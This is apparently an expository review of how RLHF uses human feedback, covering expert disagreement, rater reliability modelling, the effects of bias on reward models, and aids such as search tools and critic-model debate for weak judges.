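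Freitag and colleagues also warned that inexperienced people's ratings can be useful while translations are poor but may become too noisy as translations improve. Better systems also make rating harder for professionals. *Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (2024), a preliminary comparison, found that experts tended to score the human translations higher but often disagreed about which translation was better.

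## Do experts agree enough to set the standard?

Experts agree well on questions whose answers they can check, such as whether a proof is valid, but much less on what a good answer should do, such as how a chatbot should respond to someone who is thinking about suicide. Hiring experts can keep many mistakes out of preference data, but the developer still has to choose whose standard to follow when they want different things.

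### Measuring agreement

Suppose three doctors each score many chatbot answers from 1 to 5. Counting how often their scores match can be misleading, because doctors who give nearly everything a 4 will usually match even if they barely read the answers. Two common measures avoid this problem.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers, rather than from differences between the raters or from noise. Researchers often treat a value below 0.40 as poor agreement and one of 0.75 or more as excellent.

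Krippendorff's alpha compares the raters' disagreement about the same answer with the disagreement that would arise if someone shuffled all their scores:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as chance would predict. A negative alpha means that raters disagree about the same answer more than they would by chance. This can happen even if they don't rank the answers in opposite orders. If one doctor gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, they disagree every time, while two scores drawn at random from all their scores would differ only half the time. Alpha is then close to −1.

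Alpha can also be low when most raters agree. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.34 for experts answering multiple-choice questions about research papers, although at least two of the three experts agreed on 92% of the questions. A two-to-one split counts as majority agreement, but two of the three pairs of experts still disagree.

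### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 answers that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 gave to invented messages about mental health problems. After practising for 90 minutes with a detailed scoring guide, the psychiatrists worked separately and scored each answer on eight qualities from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it.

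Agreement was poor on all eight, with intraclass correlations from 0.087 to 0.295. The table shows four of them, with each psychiatrist's average score. "Boundaries" means how clearly an answer states the chatbot's limits and says when to seek professional help.

| Quality | Intraclass correlation | Alpha | A's average | B's average | C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
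| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The negative alpha for boundaries comes largely from psychiatrist C, who gave 92% of the answers a 2. Psychiatrist A gave 170 answers a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. This is close to the example of the two doctors who never vary their scores, so the negative alpha mainly reflects a difference in strictness.

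Jafari and colleagues report that the six answers that divided the psychiatrists most all concerned suicide or self-harm. Scores for answers about suicidal thoughts differed from the three psychiatrists' average by 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Answers about hallucinations were slightly more disputed overall.

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different outlooks. Psychiatrist A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed a safe answer even if it offered little help. B asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and regarded a safe but cold answer as a failure because the person might close the chat and not try again. C emphasised cultural context, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional.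 C wanted this reminder because a chatbot can't know how isolated a user is or what help they can get.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more practice would have removed the disagreement, because agreeing would have required one psychiatrist to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. They may be right about some of the disagreement, but the scoring guide also left a gap. For boundaries, an answer scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and 4 if it states its role clearly and recommends professional care. An answer that recommends a doctor, avoids diagnosis and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. Psychiatrist A could reasonably give it a 4 and psychiatrist C a 2. A better guide would have covered this case, though the psychiatrists might still have disagreed about the score.

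The three outlooks don't explain all the scores either. C gave high scores for severity, and in the researchers' scoring guide a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm, so C apparently found the answers less harmful than the other two did. The researchers took the scores to mean that C found the answers more harmful.

The study used only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it can't show how common each outlook is in the profession. The researchers present the result as proof that such disagreement can occur, and they call for replication with other panels. Each psychiatrist also scored each answer only once, so the study can't show how consistently any of them would score the same answer again.

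The study probably also overstates the problem for RLHF, which usually learns from comparisons. A psychiatrist who scores every answer one point lower than a colleague does will still choose the same answer from each pair, but the intraclass correlation used here counts that difference as disagreement. Nobody asked the three psychiatrists to choose between answers, so they may agree more on choices than on scores.

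### What averaging can do

Suppose psychiatrists with these outlooks give overall scores to three possible answers to someone who mentions self-harm. The scores are invented.

| Answer | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very warm, gives a crisis line, never says it is an AI | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Cold, gives a crisis line, explains its limits in full | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Fairly warm, gives no crisis line, briefly says it is an AI | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.7 |

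A thinks the first answer is good, B thinks it is excellent and C thinks it fails. Its average score of 3.3 makes it look mediocre, which none of the three believes.

Averaging also puts the third answer first, although it is nobody's favourite and leaves out the crisis line. If the psychiatrists compared the answers in pairs, the third would lose to each of the others by two votes to one. So the pooling method decides whether training favours an answer with a crisis line or one without. Jafari and colleagues similarly call averaging a policy choice, because it produces a compromise that no clinician has proposed.

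### Where experts agree more closely

Clinicians can agree about suicide risk when they answer specific questions. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users. They used a 30-item form with questions such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, and all three gave the same rating 75% of the time (alpha = 0.77).

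All six clinicians worked for the same company, trained together and received feedback during the study, which may have raised their agreement. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an earlier trial in which 15 clinicians with less training agreed only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the question. In the later study, the most common disagreement between two clinicians was a rating of "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other.

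Agreement also depends on what experts are judging. In Chi and colleagues' study of emotional support, two clinically trained annotators agreed well on whether a reply soothed the user, with a kappa of 0.80. (Kappa, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.) They agreed less on whether a reply endorsed the user's explanation, which lay raters often failed to notice, with a kappa of 0.40. *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026) asked experts whether they would keep the therapeutic principle a model had chosen or prefer a different one, and their agreement was close to chance. Choosing a principle is a matter of strategy, so therapy experts may agree least on the most important decisions.

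Experts marking mathematical proofs, by contrast, usually agreed. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 experts in competition mathematics marked more than 5,000 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs had two judges, and the two agreed 90.4% of the time. Judges guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.8.

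If each judge errs independently with probability p, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives an error rate of about 5% per judge. A majority of three such judges would be wrong about 0.7% of the time. Most disagreements arose because a judge overlooked an error in a proof. Pointing out the error should settle these disagreements, whereas C could point out a missing disclaimer without persuading A that it mattered.

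Even in mathematics, agreement falls when judges have to make finer distinctions. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts used a marking scheme to grade 48 flawed solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

In research-level mathematics, *IMProofBench* (2025) found 94% agreement between graders on whether the final result was correct, but only 67% on whether the logic was faulty and 69% on whether the solution showed insight. Sometimes the second grader marked a solution wrong because they didn't know of a theorem the model had cited. So in a very narrow domain, experts may disagree because they know different things.

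### Criteria that don't match the scores

A developer could try to avoid some of this disagreement by asking one expert for their criteria. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether such criteria help a model imitate an expert. Nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. They later filled in a questionnaire about their background, criteria and reasoning on a few examples.

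The researchers used model editing, which makes small, targeted changes to a model's parameters, to make Llama 3.1 8B score proposals as each expert had. They first gave it only the expert's background and example scores, then added the expert's stated criteria. Adding the criteria lowered the share of scores that matched exactly for seven experts, raised it for one and left it unchanged for one. The largest drop was from 32% to 18%. When they also added the expert's reasoning, seven experts still had worse matches than with background alone.

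Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. They also point out that the questionnaire came after the scoring, so the experts may have been rationalising decisions made for other reasons. Another possible explanation is that the method is limited, since model editing was designed mainly for changing facts and a small model may handle a page of criteria badly. The experiment also involved no preference training, so a reward model might make better use of the same criteria.

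If experts do judge partly by rules they can't state, that favors preference training, because comparisons can capture an unwritten standard. But the standard has to be stable enough to learn. When Lin and colleagues asked experts to rescore some proposals after about three months, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. That percentage could come from as few as eight scores, so the true rate of change could be quite different.

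### What a rater's judgement is for

Whether disagreement is a problem depends on why the developer asked for the ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence, either of a fact or of what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, meaning their choice counts because they represent the people it affects.

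| Rater's role | What disagreement means | Whom to hire | How to pool the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Somebody has misjudged what the designers want | People who choose as the designers would | Majority vote, which the designers can overrule |
| Giving evidence of a fact | Somebody is wrong | People with the relevant expertise | Majority vote |
| Giving evidence of a community's views | The community is divided | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Keep the percentages |
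| Holding authority over the choice | People with a right to decide want different things | A randomly chosen, representative group | A fair procedure, possibly a majority vote |

Coyne finds the first role in InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened raters partly for agreement with them. Anthropic's early work on helpful and harmless chatbots is closer to the second role, because it let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not select them for agreement.

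If raters are supposed to represent the public, a developer who removes those who disagree with the designers defeats the purpose. Raters may also disagree because their instructions are vague. A rater asked to judge whether an answer is "harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, public opinion or their own view. Coyne suggests that this partly explains the low agreement in many RLHF projects.

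The distinction helps explain the studies of clinicians. The clinicians in the study by Bentley and colleagues were applying the judgement of the people who wrote the form. Their high agreement shows that they could use the form consistently, but not that it sets the right standard. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues had more freedom to apply their own standards.

Experts can give evidence on how likely the patient with calf pain is to have a clot after a long flight. If two doctors disagree about that, at least one is wrong, and consulting more doctors or better ones makes sense. Deciding how many people with strained muscles should go to a clinic to catch one clot is a different kind of question. Doctors know the consequences, but patients bear many of them and may have a better claim to decide. Likewise, psychiatrists can say whether a disclaimer tends to drive users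 away, but their training doesn't settle how much a company should care about that.

Coyne recommends splitting a judgement into parts and collecting ratings for each from people suited to judge it. A pharmacologist might check a dose, while a representative group decides how the chatbot should handle a political controversy. That seems right for narrow domains, where a randomly chosen group can't check the dose. Coyne acknowledges that this leaves open how to weigh the parts against one another. A single preference between two complete answers still combines all the parts.

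### Acceptable answers that pooling hides

Raters who prefer different answers may still accept one another's choices. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that pooling their preferences can hide this. For example, someone asked for the year of Malaysia's independence could reasonably answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. If developers treat only the more popular date as correct, the training target excludes the other, even though many people would accept it.

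To test this, the researchers gave 20 Malaysian participants questions on topics such as language, religion and work. Three participants judged each question's three answers and could accept as many as they liked. For 85 of the 107 questions, a majority accepted at least two of the answers, so choosing a single winner would have discarded at least one accepted answer.

The participants were ordinary people, so the study doesn't show that experts would be equally flexible. About 80% of the questions had two or more answers that a majority accepted, but this is weaker evidence of flexibility than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and accepting at that rate at random would have produced almost exactly the same share. Their written reasons are better evidence. For instance, on a question about using Malay at a private company, all three participants accepted a practical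 answer, and two of them also accepted one that explained the tension between workplace norms and the language's place in national identity.

Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, and RLHF doesn't have to settle on a single answer. Suppose two answers are equally common in the reference model and 55% of raters prefer the first. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, the reward gap is only 0.2. The best policy then gives the first answer 55% of the time at λ = 1, 69% at λ = 0.25 and 98% at λ = 0.05. Strong optimisation can nearly eliminate an answer that almost half the raters preferred. A comparison also doesn't record how strongly a rater feels, so it can't show whether C thinks an answer without a disclaimer is dangerous or simply likes it a little less.

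## What does a reward model learn from raters of unequal skill?

A reward model learns the preferences of the whole pool of raters, so each group influences it in proportion to the number of choices that group makes. If the less skilled raters make random mistakes, the model still tends to rank answers correctly, but with smaller gaps between their scores. If those raters share a mistaken preference and greatly outnumber the experts, the model learns the wrong ranking. Researchers have tried to estimate how reliable each rater is, but they can't tell from the choices alone whether a rater who disagrees with everyone else is an expert or just wrong.

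### Ten doctors and ninety other raters

Suppose 100 people, 10 of them doctors, compare two answers to the calf question. The correct answer sends the patient to a doctor today, and the wrong one explains persuasively why the pain must be a strain. Doctors prefer the correct answer 90% of the time. The other raters prefer the wrong one 60% of the time. (The figures are invented, and the example leaves aside questions on which experts disagree on principle.)

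If doctors make a share s of the comparisons, the pool prefers the correct answer with probability

0.9s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.5s

If 10% of the raters are doctors, raters prefer the correct answer in 45% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, the reward gap is ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20, so the correct answer scores slightly below the wrong one. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often, the best policy at λ = 0.1 gives the correct one only 12% of the time.

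Now suppose the other raters have no preference and guess. The pool then prefers the correct answer 54% of the time, the gap is +0.16, and the best policy gives the correct answer 83% of the time. The table shows how the policy's share of correct answers depends on the number of doctors.

| Share of comparisons by doctors | Correct answers if the others lean towards the wrong one | Correct answers if the others guess |
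|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 12% | 83% |
| 20% | 50% | 96% |
| 30% | 88% | 99% |

Raters' random errors weaken the signal, but a bias they share can reverse it. If the raters who aren't doctors guess, even a few doctors are enough to make the pooled comparisons favor the right answer. If those raters lean towards the wrong answer, doctors have to make more than 20% of the comparisons for the pool to favor the right one.

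When raters share a bias, collecting more comparisons from the same pool makes the wrong answer more likely to win the majority. If 10% of the raters are doctors and the others lean toward the wrong answer, the correct answer wins a majority of 100 comparisons about 16% of the time, and a majority of 1,000 less than 0.1% of the time. If the others guess at random instead, the same increase raises the chance of a correct majority from 79% to over 99%. A developer would rarely collect 1,000 comparisons of one pair, but a shared habit, such as trusting confident explanations, can have the same effect across many pairs.

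Majority voting doesn't help either. If five raters from the biased pool judge each pair and training uses only the majority's choice, the correct answer wins 41% of the time instead of 45%. The best policy then gives the correct answer about 2% of the time.

### The damage from random error

Random error can still do harm when comparisons are limited and optimisation is strong. In the 2023 paper *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues built simulated raters from OpenAI's language models as a cheap substitute for crowd workers. Models trained on comparisons from a single GPT-4 prompt kept improving as optimisation became stronger, while those trained on human comparisons improved at first and then got worse. Dubois and colleagues suspected that the human raters' variability was partly responsible for the decline.

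To test this, they reversed 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the simulated choices at random, trained a reward model on each set, and used it to pick the best of many answers. Overoptimisation appeared once they reversed 25% of the choices. With fewer reversed, picking from more answers kept improving the result.

Reversing a quarter of the choices turns a 90% preference into a 70% one and cuts the reward gap from 2.2 to 0.85. The better answer still gets the higher reward, but with a limited number of comparisons, a weak preference is harder to distinguish from chance. The reward model therefore makes more errors, which strong optimisation exploits, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

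Dubois and colleagues also asked people to compare the trained models' answers with DaVinci003's. A model trained with PPO on the consistent GPT-4 rater's choices won 50% of the time. One trained on noisier simulated choices won 43%, about the same as the 44% for the model before preference training. The noisier choices combined 13 simulated raters and also included random reversals, so the reversals may not explain the whole difference. The 25% threshold would probably also change with a different model or with more than the 10,000 comparisons used here.

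### Reliability that depends on the question

A reward model could make better use of its raters if it knew whom to trust on which question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let rater reliability β depend on both the rater and the comparison:

P(rater i prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β_i(A, B) × (r_A − r_B)))

If doctors have β = 1 on the calf question, their 90% preference implies a true reward gap of 2.2. The other raters choose the correct answer less often than they would by guessing, so their β must be negative, in this case −0.18. But the same raters might have β close to 1 if the wrong answer were obviously absurd.

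A single reliability score for each rater can hide this. Suppose nine in ten questions are easy, and the other raters get 90% of those right but only 40% of the rest. Overall, they are right 85% of the time, compared with 90% for the doctors. If a developer weighted raters by their log-odds of being right, a doctor's choice would count about 1.3 times as much as anyone else's.

On the hard questions, the one doctor among ten raters adds an average of 0.8 votes to the correct answer's lead, while the other nine together subtract 1.8. For the correct answer to lead on average, the doctor's vote would have to count more than 2.25 times as much as each of the others. A score based mainly on easy questions therefore gives the doctor too little weight on the hard ones, where the doctor's knowledge is needed.

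Daniels-Koch and Freedman used two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and walking on two legs, to test how much choosing the right rater helps. The four raters were programs, each most reliable in a different part of the task. The walker's average score over five runs was 259 when the learning algorithm picked a rater at random for each comparison, and 890 when it picked the most reliable one each time. On the pole task, the average rose from 396 to 756, but individual runs varied so much that this gain is less certain.

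Some comparisons paired clips from different raters' areas of expertise, so no rater could judge them reliably. Comparing more similar clips avoided this problem and raised the walking score further, to 950. But it lowered the pole task score from 756 to 580, possibly because very similar clips provide little information.

These results show how much knowing whom to ask can help, but the researchers gave the algorithm each rater's true reliability, which they acknowledge would be impossible with people. No rater had a negative β, so the experiment tested the effects of guessing, not of shared bias.

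### Estimating who is reliable

In practice, a developer has to estimate reliability from the raters' answers. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, did this for supervised fine-tuning, where raters label examples instead of comparing outputs. They treated each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a guess:

P(rater i gives label y) = β_i × P_model(y) + (1 − β_i) / K

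K is the number of possible labels, and β_i ranges from 0 for a rater who guesses to 1 for a perfect expert. Training adjusts the model and every β_i together. A rater whose labels fit the model's predictions gets a higher β_i and more influence on the model, while a rater whose labels look random has little influence.

One test used crowd workers' labels of whether Wikipedia comments contained personal attacks, taken from the 150 workers who agreed least with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed most. With one label per comment, accuracy was 92.4% when training modelled the raters and 84.7% when it ignored who had supplied each label. Accuracy also rose on two similar datasets, but the benefit would probably be smaller in an ordinary pool of raters, since these pools were deliberately mixed. On a fourth dataset, where trained raters of similar quality had labelled emotions, modelling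 the raters made almost no difference (−0.2 to +0.4 points).

The method can also learn a separate β for each subject. In a simulation, three raters each knew a different one of three sets of questions, so two were unreliable on every question. Estimating reliability by subject raised the largest model's accuracy from 54.9% to 61.4%. The algorithm was given the set each question came from, whereas a developer may have to work out which kind of expertise a question needs.

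Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimated rewards and rater reliability together from comparisons. Their largest dataset contains about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces is older. Its creators had already removed workers who failed questions with known answers, and modelling the remaining workers' reliability raised accuracy only from 79.01% to 79.21%. When the researchers added simulated spammers, up to 44% of the pool, their method's rankings stayed fairly accurate, while those of the plain Bradley–Terry model became much worse.

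Adjusting for rater reliability has had mixed results on chatbot answers. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used comparisons by 227 raters, including some domain experts. They estimated each rater's reliability, dropped pairs that looked like ties after accounting for it, and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. This raised the DPO model's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 43.7 to 46.6 with Llama 3 8B, but lowered it from 78.2 to 77.1 with Qwen2.5 7B.

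Even the gain for Llama may have little to do with distinguishing good raters from bad ones. Just removing the comparisons that raters felt least confident about raised the score to 45.2, about half the full gain. The lowest reliability estimates also came mainly from people who had labelled very few pairs, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a lack of data. A specialist hired for a few difficult questions could get a low estimate for the same reason.

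Another approach is to assume that raters care about different things. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with four parts that each score a clip of simulated movement. A separate part of the network sets how much each score counts for that clip. On a hopping task, one part seemed to score a stable gait more highly, and another forward progress.

With comparisons from 100 raters, this raised the average score on six movement tasks from 77.4 to 84.3, relative to the same model with only one scoring part. With 10 raters, it made almost no difference on these tasks. It also didn't help with every robot-arm task. Success at opening a door fell from 80.8% to 74.7%, and success at closing a window hardly changed.

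The weights in this method depend on the clip, not the rater, so it can't give an expert more influence. On the calf question, the reward model would still be trained to match the pool's 45% preference for the correct answer.

### The lone expert and the lone crank

Suppose nine raters agree on a series of answers and a tenth keeps disagreeing. The tenth may know something the others don't, or may be consistently wrong. Without known correct answers or other evidence about quality, both explanations fit the data equally well.

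The reason is that the formula for a rater's choice depends only on β multiplied by the reward gap, so doubling every reward and halving every β leaves the predictions unchanged. Shejole and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by fixing the overall size of the rewards. But that doesn't rule out reversing the sign of every reward and every β, which also leaves the predictions unchanged. The choices in the calf example therefore have two possible explanations.

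| | Reward gap in favour of the correct answer | Doctors' β | Other raters' β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors are experts | +2.2 | 1 | −0.18 |
| Doctors are cranks | −2.2 | −1 | 0.18 |

Both rows predict that doctors choose the correct answer 90% of the time and the others 40%. More comparisons from these raters could never show which row is true.

An algorithm can choose between them only with an extra assumption. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which gives every comparison its own reliability weight, assumes that most comparisons are reliable. That is sensible when only a few raters are careless. But in the calf example, 55% of the choices favour the wrong answer, so an algorithm that made this assumption would treat the doctors as unreliable. Scoring raters by how often they agree with the majority has the same effect, since the doctors would agree with it 10%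 of the time and the others 60%.

Ghiasvand and colleagues found that an unreliable majority can mislead such a method. They simulated three raters who all labelled the same two-option questions about everyday physics. One rater was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10% of the time. The 1979 Dawid–Skene method estimates each rater's error rates from the pattern of agreement among them, then uses those rates to infer the true labels. The table shows the accuracy of a 250-million-parameter model after training on these labels in four ways.

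| Use of the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train on the labels that Dawid–Skene infers | 35.1% |
| Train on the majority's labels | 39.3% |
| Train on all labels and ignore who gave them | 48.1% |
| Model each rater's reliability during training | 64.8% |

The contrast was even greater for a model with 780 million parameters when each question had a label from only one of the three raters. Ignoring the raters' identities gave 26% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the model had learned the majority's wrong answers. Modelling the raters' reliability during training gave 76%, close to the 78% with correct labels.

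The labels alone can't explain how the algorithm identified the good rater, but the model had most likely learned some everyday physics in pretraining, so its early predictions agreed more often with that rater. Two other results fit this explanation. Across the five datasets with simulated raters, when only one rater in three was reliable, the method's average advantage grew with model size. On the physics questions, the smaller model reached 66% when the algorithm updated its reliability estimates quickly, but only 41% when it updated them slowly. With slow updates, the model had probably learned the wrong answers before the algorithm could identify the raters who gave them as unreliable.

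If that explanation is right, the method would be less useful in a narrow domain where the model has little knowledge. A model with no knowledge of blood clots might also score the persuasive answer as more plausible, and would then learn to treat the wrong raters as reliable.

Reliability is also harder to estimate when questions have only two options. The algorithm estimated the good rater's reliability at 0.28 on the two-option physics questions, when the true value was 0.9. Its estimates for good raters on questions with more options were between 0.81 and 0.99. Preference comparisons usually have two options, so estimating reliability from them may be similarly difficult.

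### Raters who contradict themselves

Asking people the same question twice gives another clue to their reliability. A doctor who chooses the correct answer 90% of the time, independently on each occasion, will repeat their choice 82% of the time. A non-expert who chooses the wrong answer 60% of the time will repeat theirs only 52% of the time, barely more often than someone who guesses, so a repeat test would tell the two apart.

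But perhaps 60% of the non-experts always choose the wrong answer and 40% always choose the correct one. The pool's preferences would be the same, yet every non-expert would be consistent, and the doctors would look unreliable by comparison. Asking raters the same question again can reveal who is guessing, but it can't reveal a mistake that a rater makes every time.

Raters contradict themselves, sometimes by a wide margin. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that one person in the PRISM dataset had scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They also examined *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of prompts that people rated for harmfulness from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. For pairs of prompts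 that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues then split the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. The less consistent half gave harm scores 13.19 points lower on average, so their supposed errors did not cancel out. The researchers report that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

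The 18.6% figure may be too high. It comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. If the simulation used about 150 prompts, 18.6% combines both sets of changes, and removing the less consistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts.

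The study's measure of consistency in this part of the analysis is also flawed. The study grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm, and counted raters as inconsistent if their scores varied a lot within a theme relative to how much they varied overall. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A clinician might give a low score to a question about supporting a friend who self-harms and a high score to a request for methods. Someone who finds the whole subject alarming might score both high and appear more consistent. Removing "inconsistent" raters could therefore remove some of those who distinguish most carefully between prompts.

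The effect on RLHF is also unknown. Raters in *PluriHarms* rated individual prompts and never compared answers. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters or giving them less weight would improve a reward model.

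## What improves feedback where few people can judge?

When no rater can judge a question, weighting raters by their reliability can't help, so developers have tried to make judging easier. The most dependable method is to have a program check the answer, which works for much of mathematics and coding. In other fields, raters choose better when they can look things up, and training a model against criteria that experts helped develop can improve its answers. But extra help can also make raters more confident in wrong answers, and a model can learn to satisfy written criteria without becoming more useful.

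### Raters with search tools

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who also built the Skywork reward models discussed earlier, measured how much difference help makes to raters. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. The same raters then checked three similar batches of comparisons, with a different amount of help for each, and the researchers trained the model further on the results.

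| What raters had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a model's notes on the task and on how to judge it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines and AI assistants, with rules for using them | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three batches differed by up to 0.6 points. Differences between the batches could therefore account for all of the gain from unaided raters, and the notes may have added little. The gain of 3.2 points is too large for batch differences to explain.

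The rules required raters to use a search engine for factual claims and to have a model run any code. Raters could not leave the decision to a model, which may have mattered, since the score rose by only 0.1 when Liu and colleagues had models filter comparisons without any people. But the third condition added search, AI assistants and detailed rules together, so the experiment can't show which helped most.

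The benchmarks mostly cover general questions, and search is most useful to people who know what to look for. A rater who types "calf pain after flight" will soon find warnings about clots. A search about the patient with the rare metabolic disease might turn up ordinary advice on fasting before surgery, and a rater might not realise that it doesn't apply.

Research can also strengthen a mistaken belief. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people to check long answers from GPT-4 by researching online, and gave one group guidance from GPT-4 on how to do so. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong, and the guidance gave no overall advantage. People tend to notice and believe evidence that fits what they already think, and these participants knew that the model was usually, though not always, right.

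In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people discussed specialist questions with GPT-4, which answered 75% of them correctly on its own. Some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, but not overall.

An overall gain is hard to achieve because this model is already right 75% of the time, and so is a rater who always agrees with it. A rater who overruled half of the model's wrong answers but also a fifth of its right ones would be right only 72.5% of the time. The model gives three right answers for every wrong one, so a rater has to overrule wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones to do better than always agreeing. If the model were right 95% of the time, that ratio would have to exceed 19.

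Earlier research had been more optimistic. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either did alone. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to be right. They suggest that participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the chatbot. That strategy helps only while people know things the model doesn't, and lay raters in a narrow domain are the least likely to have such knowledge.

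Raters may be less prone to this bias when they compare two answers than when they check one. If both answers come from the same model, trusting the model doesn't tell the rater which to choose. This may be part of why search helped the Skywork raters.

### A second model as critic

A developer can also have another model point out possible errors to the rater. Saunders and colleagues tried this with summaries in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues with code in 2024. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites both as evidence that such critiques help people find flaws, but adds that the critic models sometimes report flaws that don't exist.

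False alarms are a serious problem when most answers are right. Suppose a tax chatbot gets 10 of every 100 answers wrong, and a critic objects to 8 of those but also to 18 of the 90 correct ones. Only 8 of its 26 objections, or 31%, are justified. A tax lawyer could quickly dismiss the other 18. A lay rater who believed every objection would reject 18 good answers to catch 8 bad ones. Ignoring the critic wouldn't help, because the rater would then catch none of the bad answers.

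Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic can help a weak judge give more accurate rewards. In their form of debate, a strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the strong model. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with solutions that a program could check.

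The researchers scored the judges on the average of how well they identified correct solutions and how well they identified incorrect ones, so a judge couldn't score well by accepting everything.

| Problems | Strong model (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 points |
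| Programming | Qwen3.5 122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5 35B (65.2%) | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| Programming | gpt-oss 120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss 20B (59.0%) | 1.4 points, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5 35B (65.2%) | Qwen3 4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points, not significant |

In the first three pairings, the critic cut the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. This helps training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for producing it.

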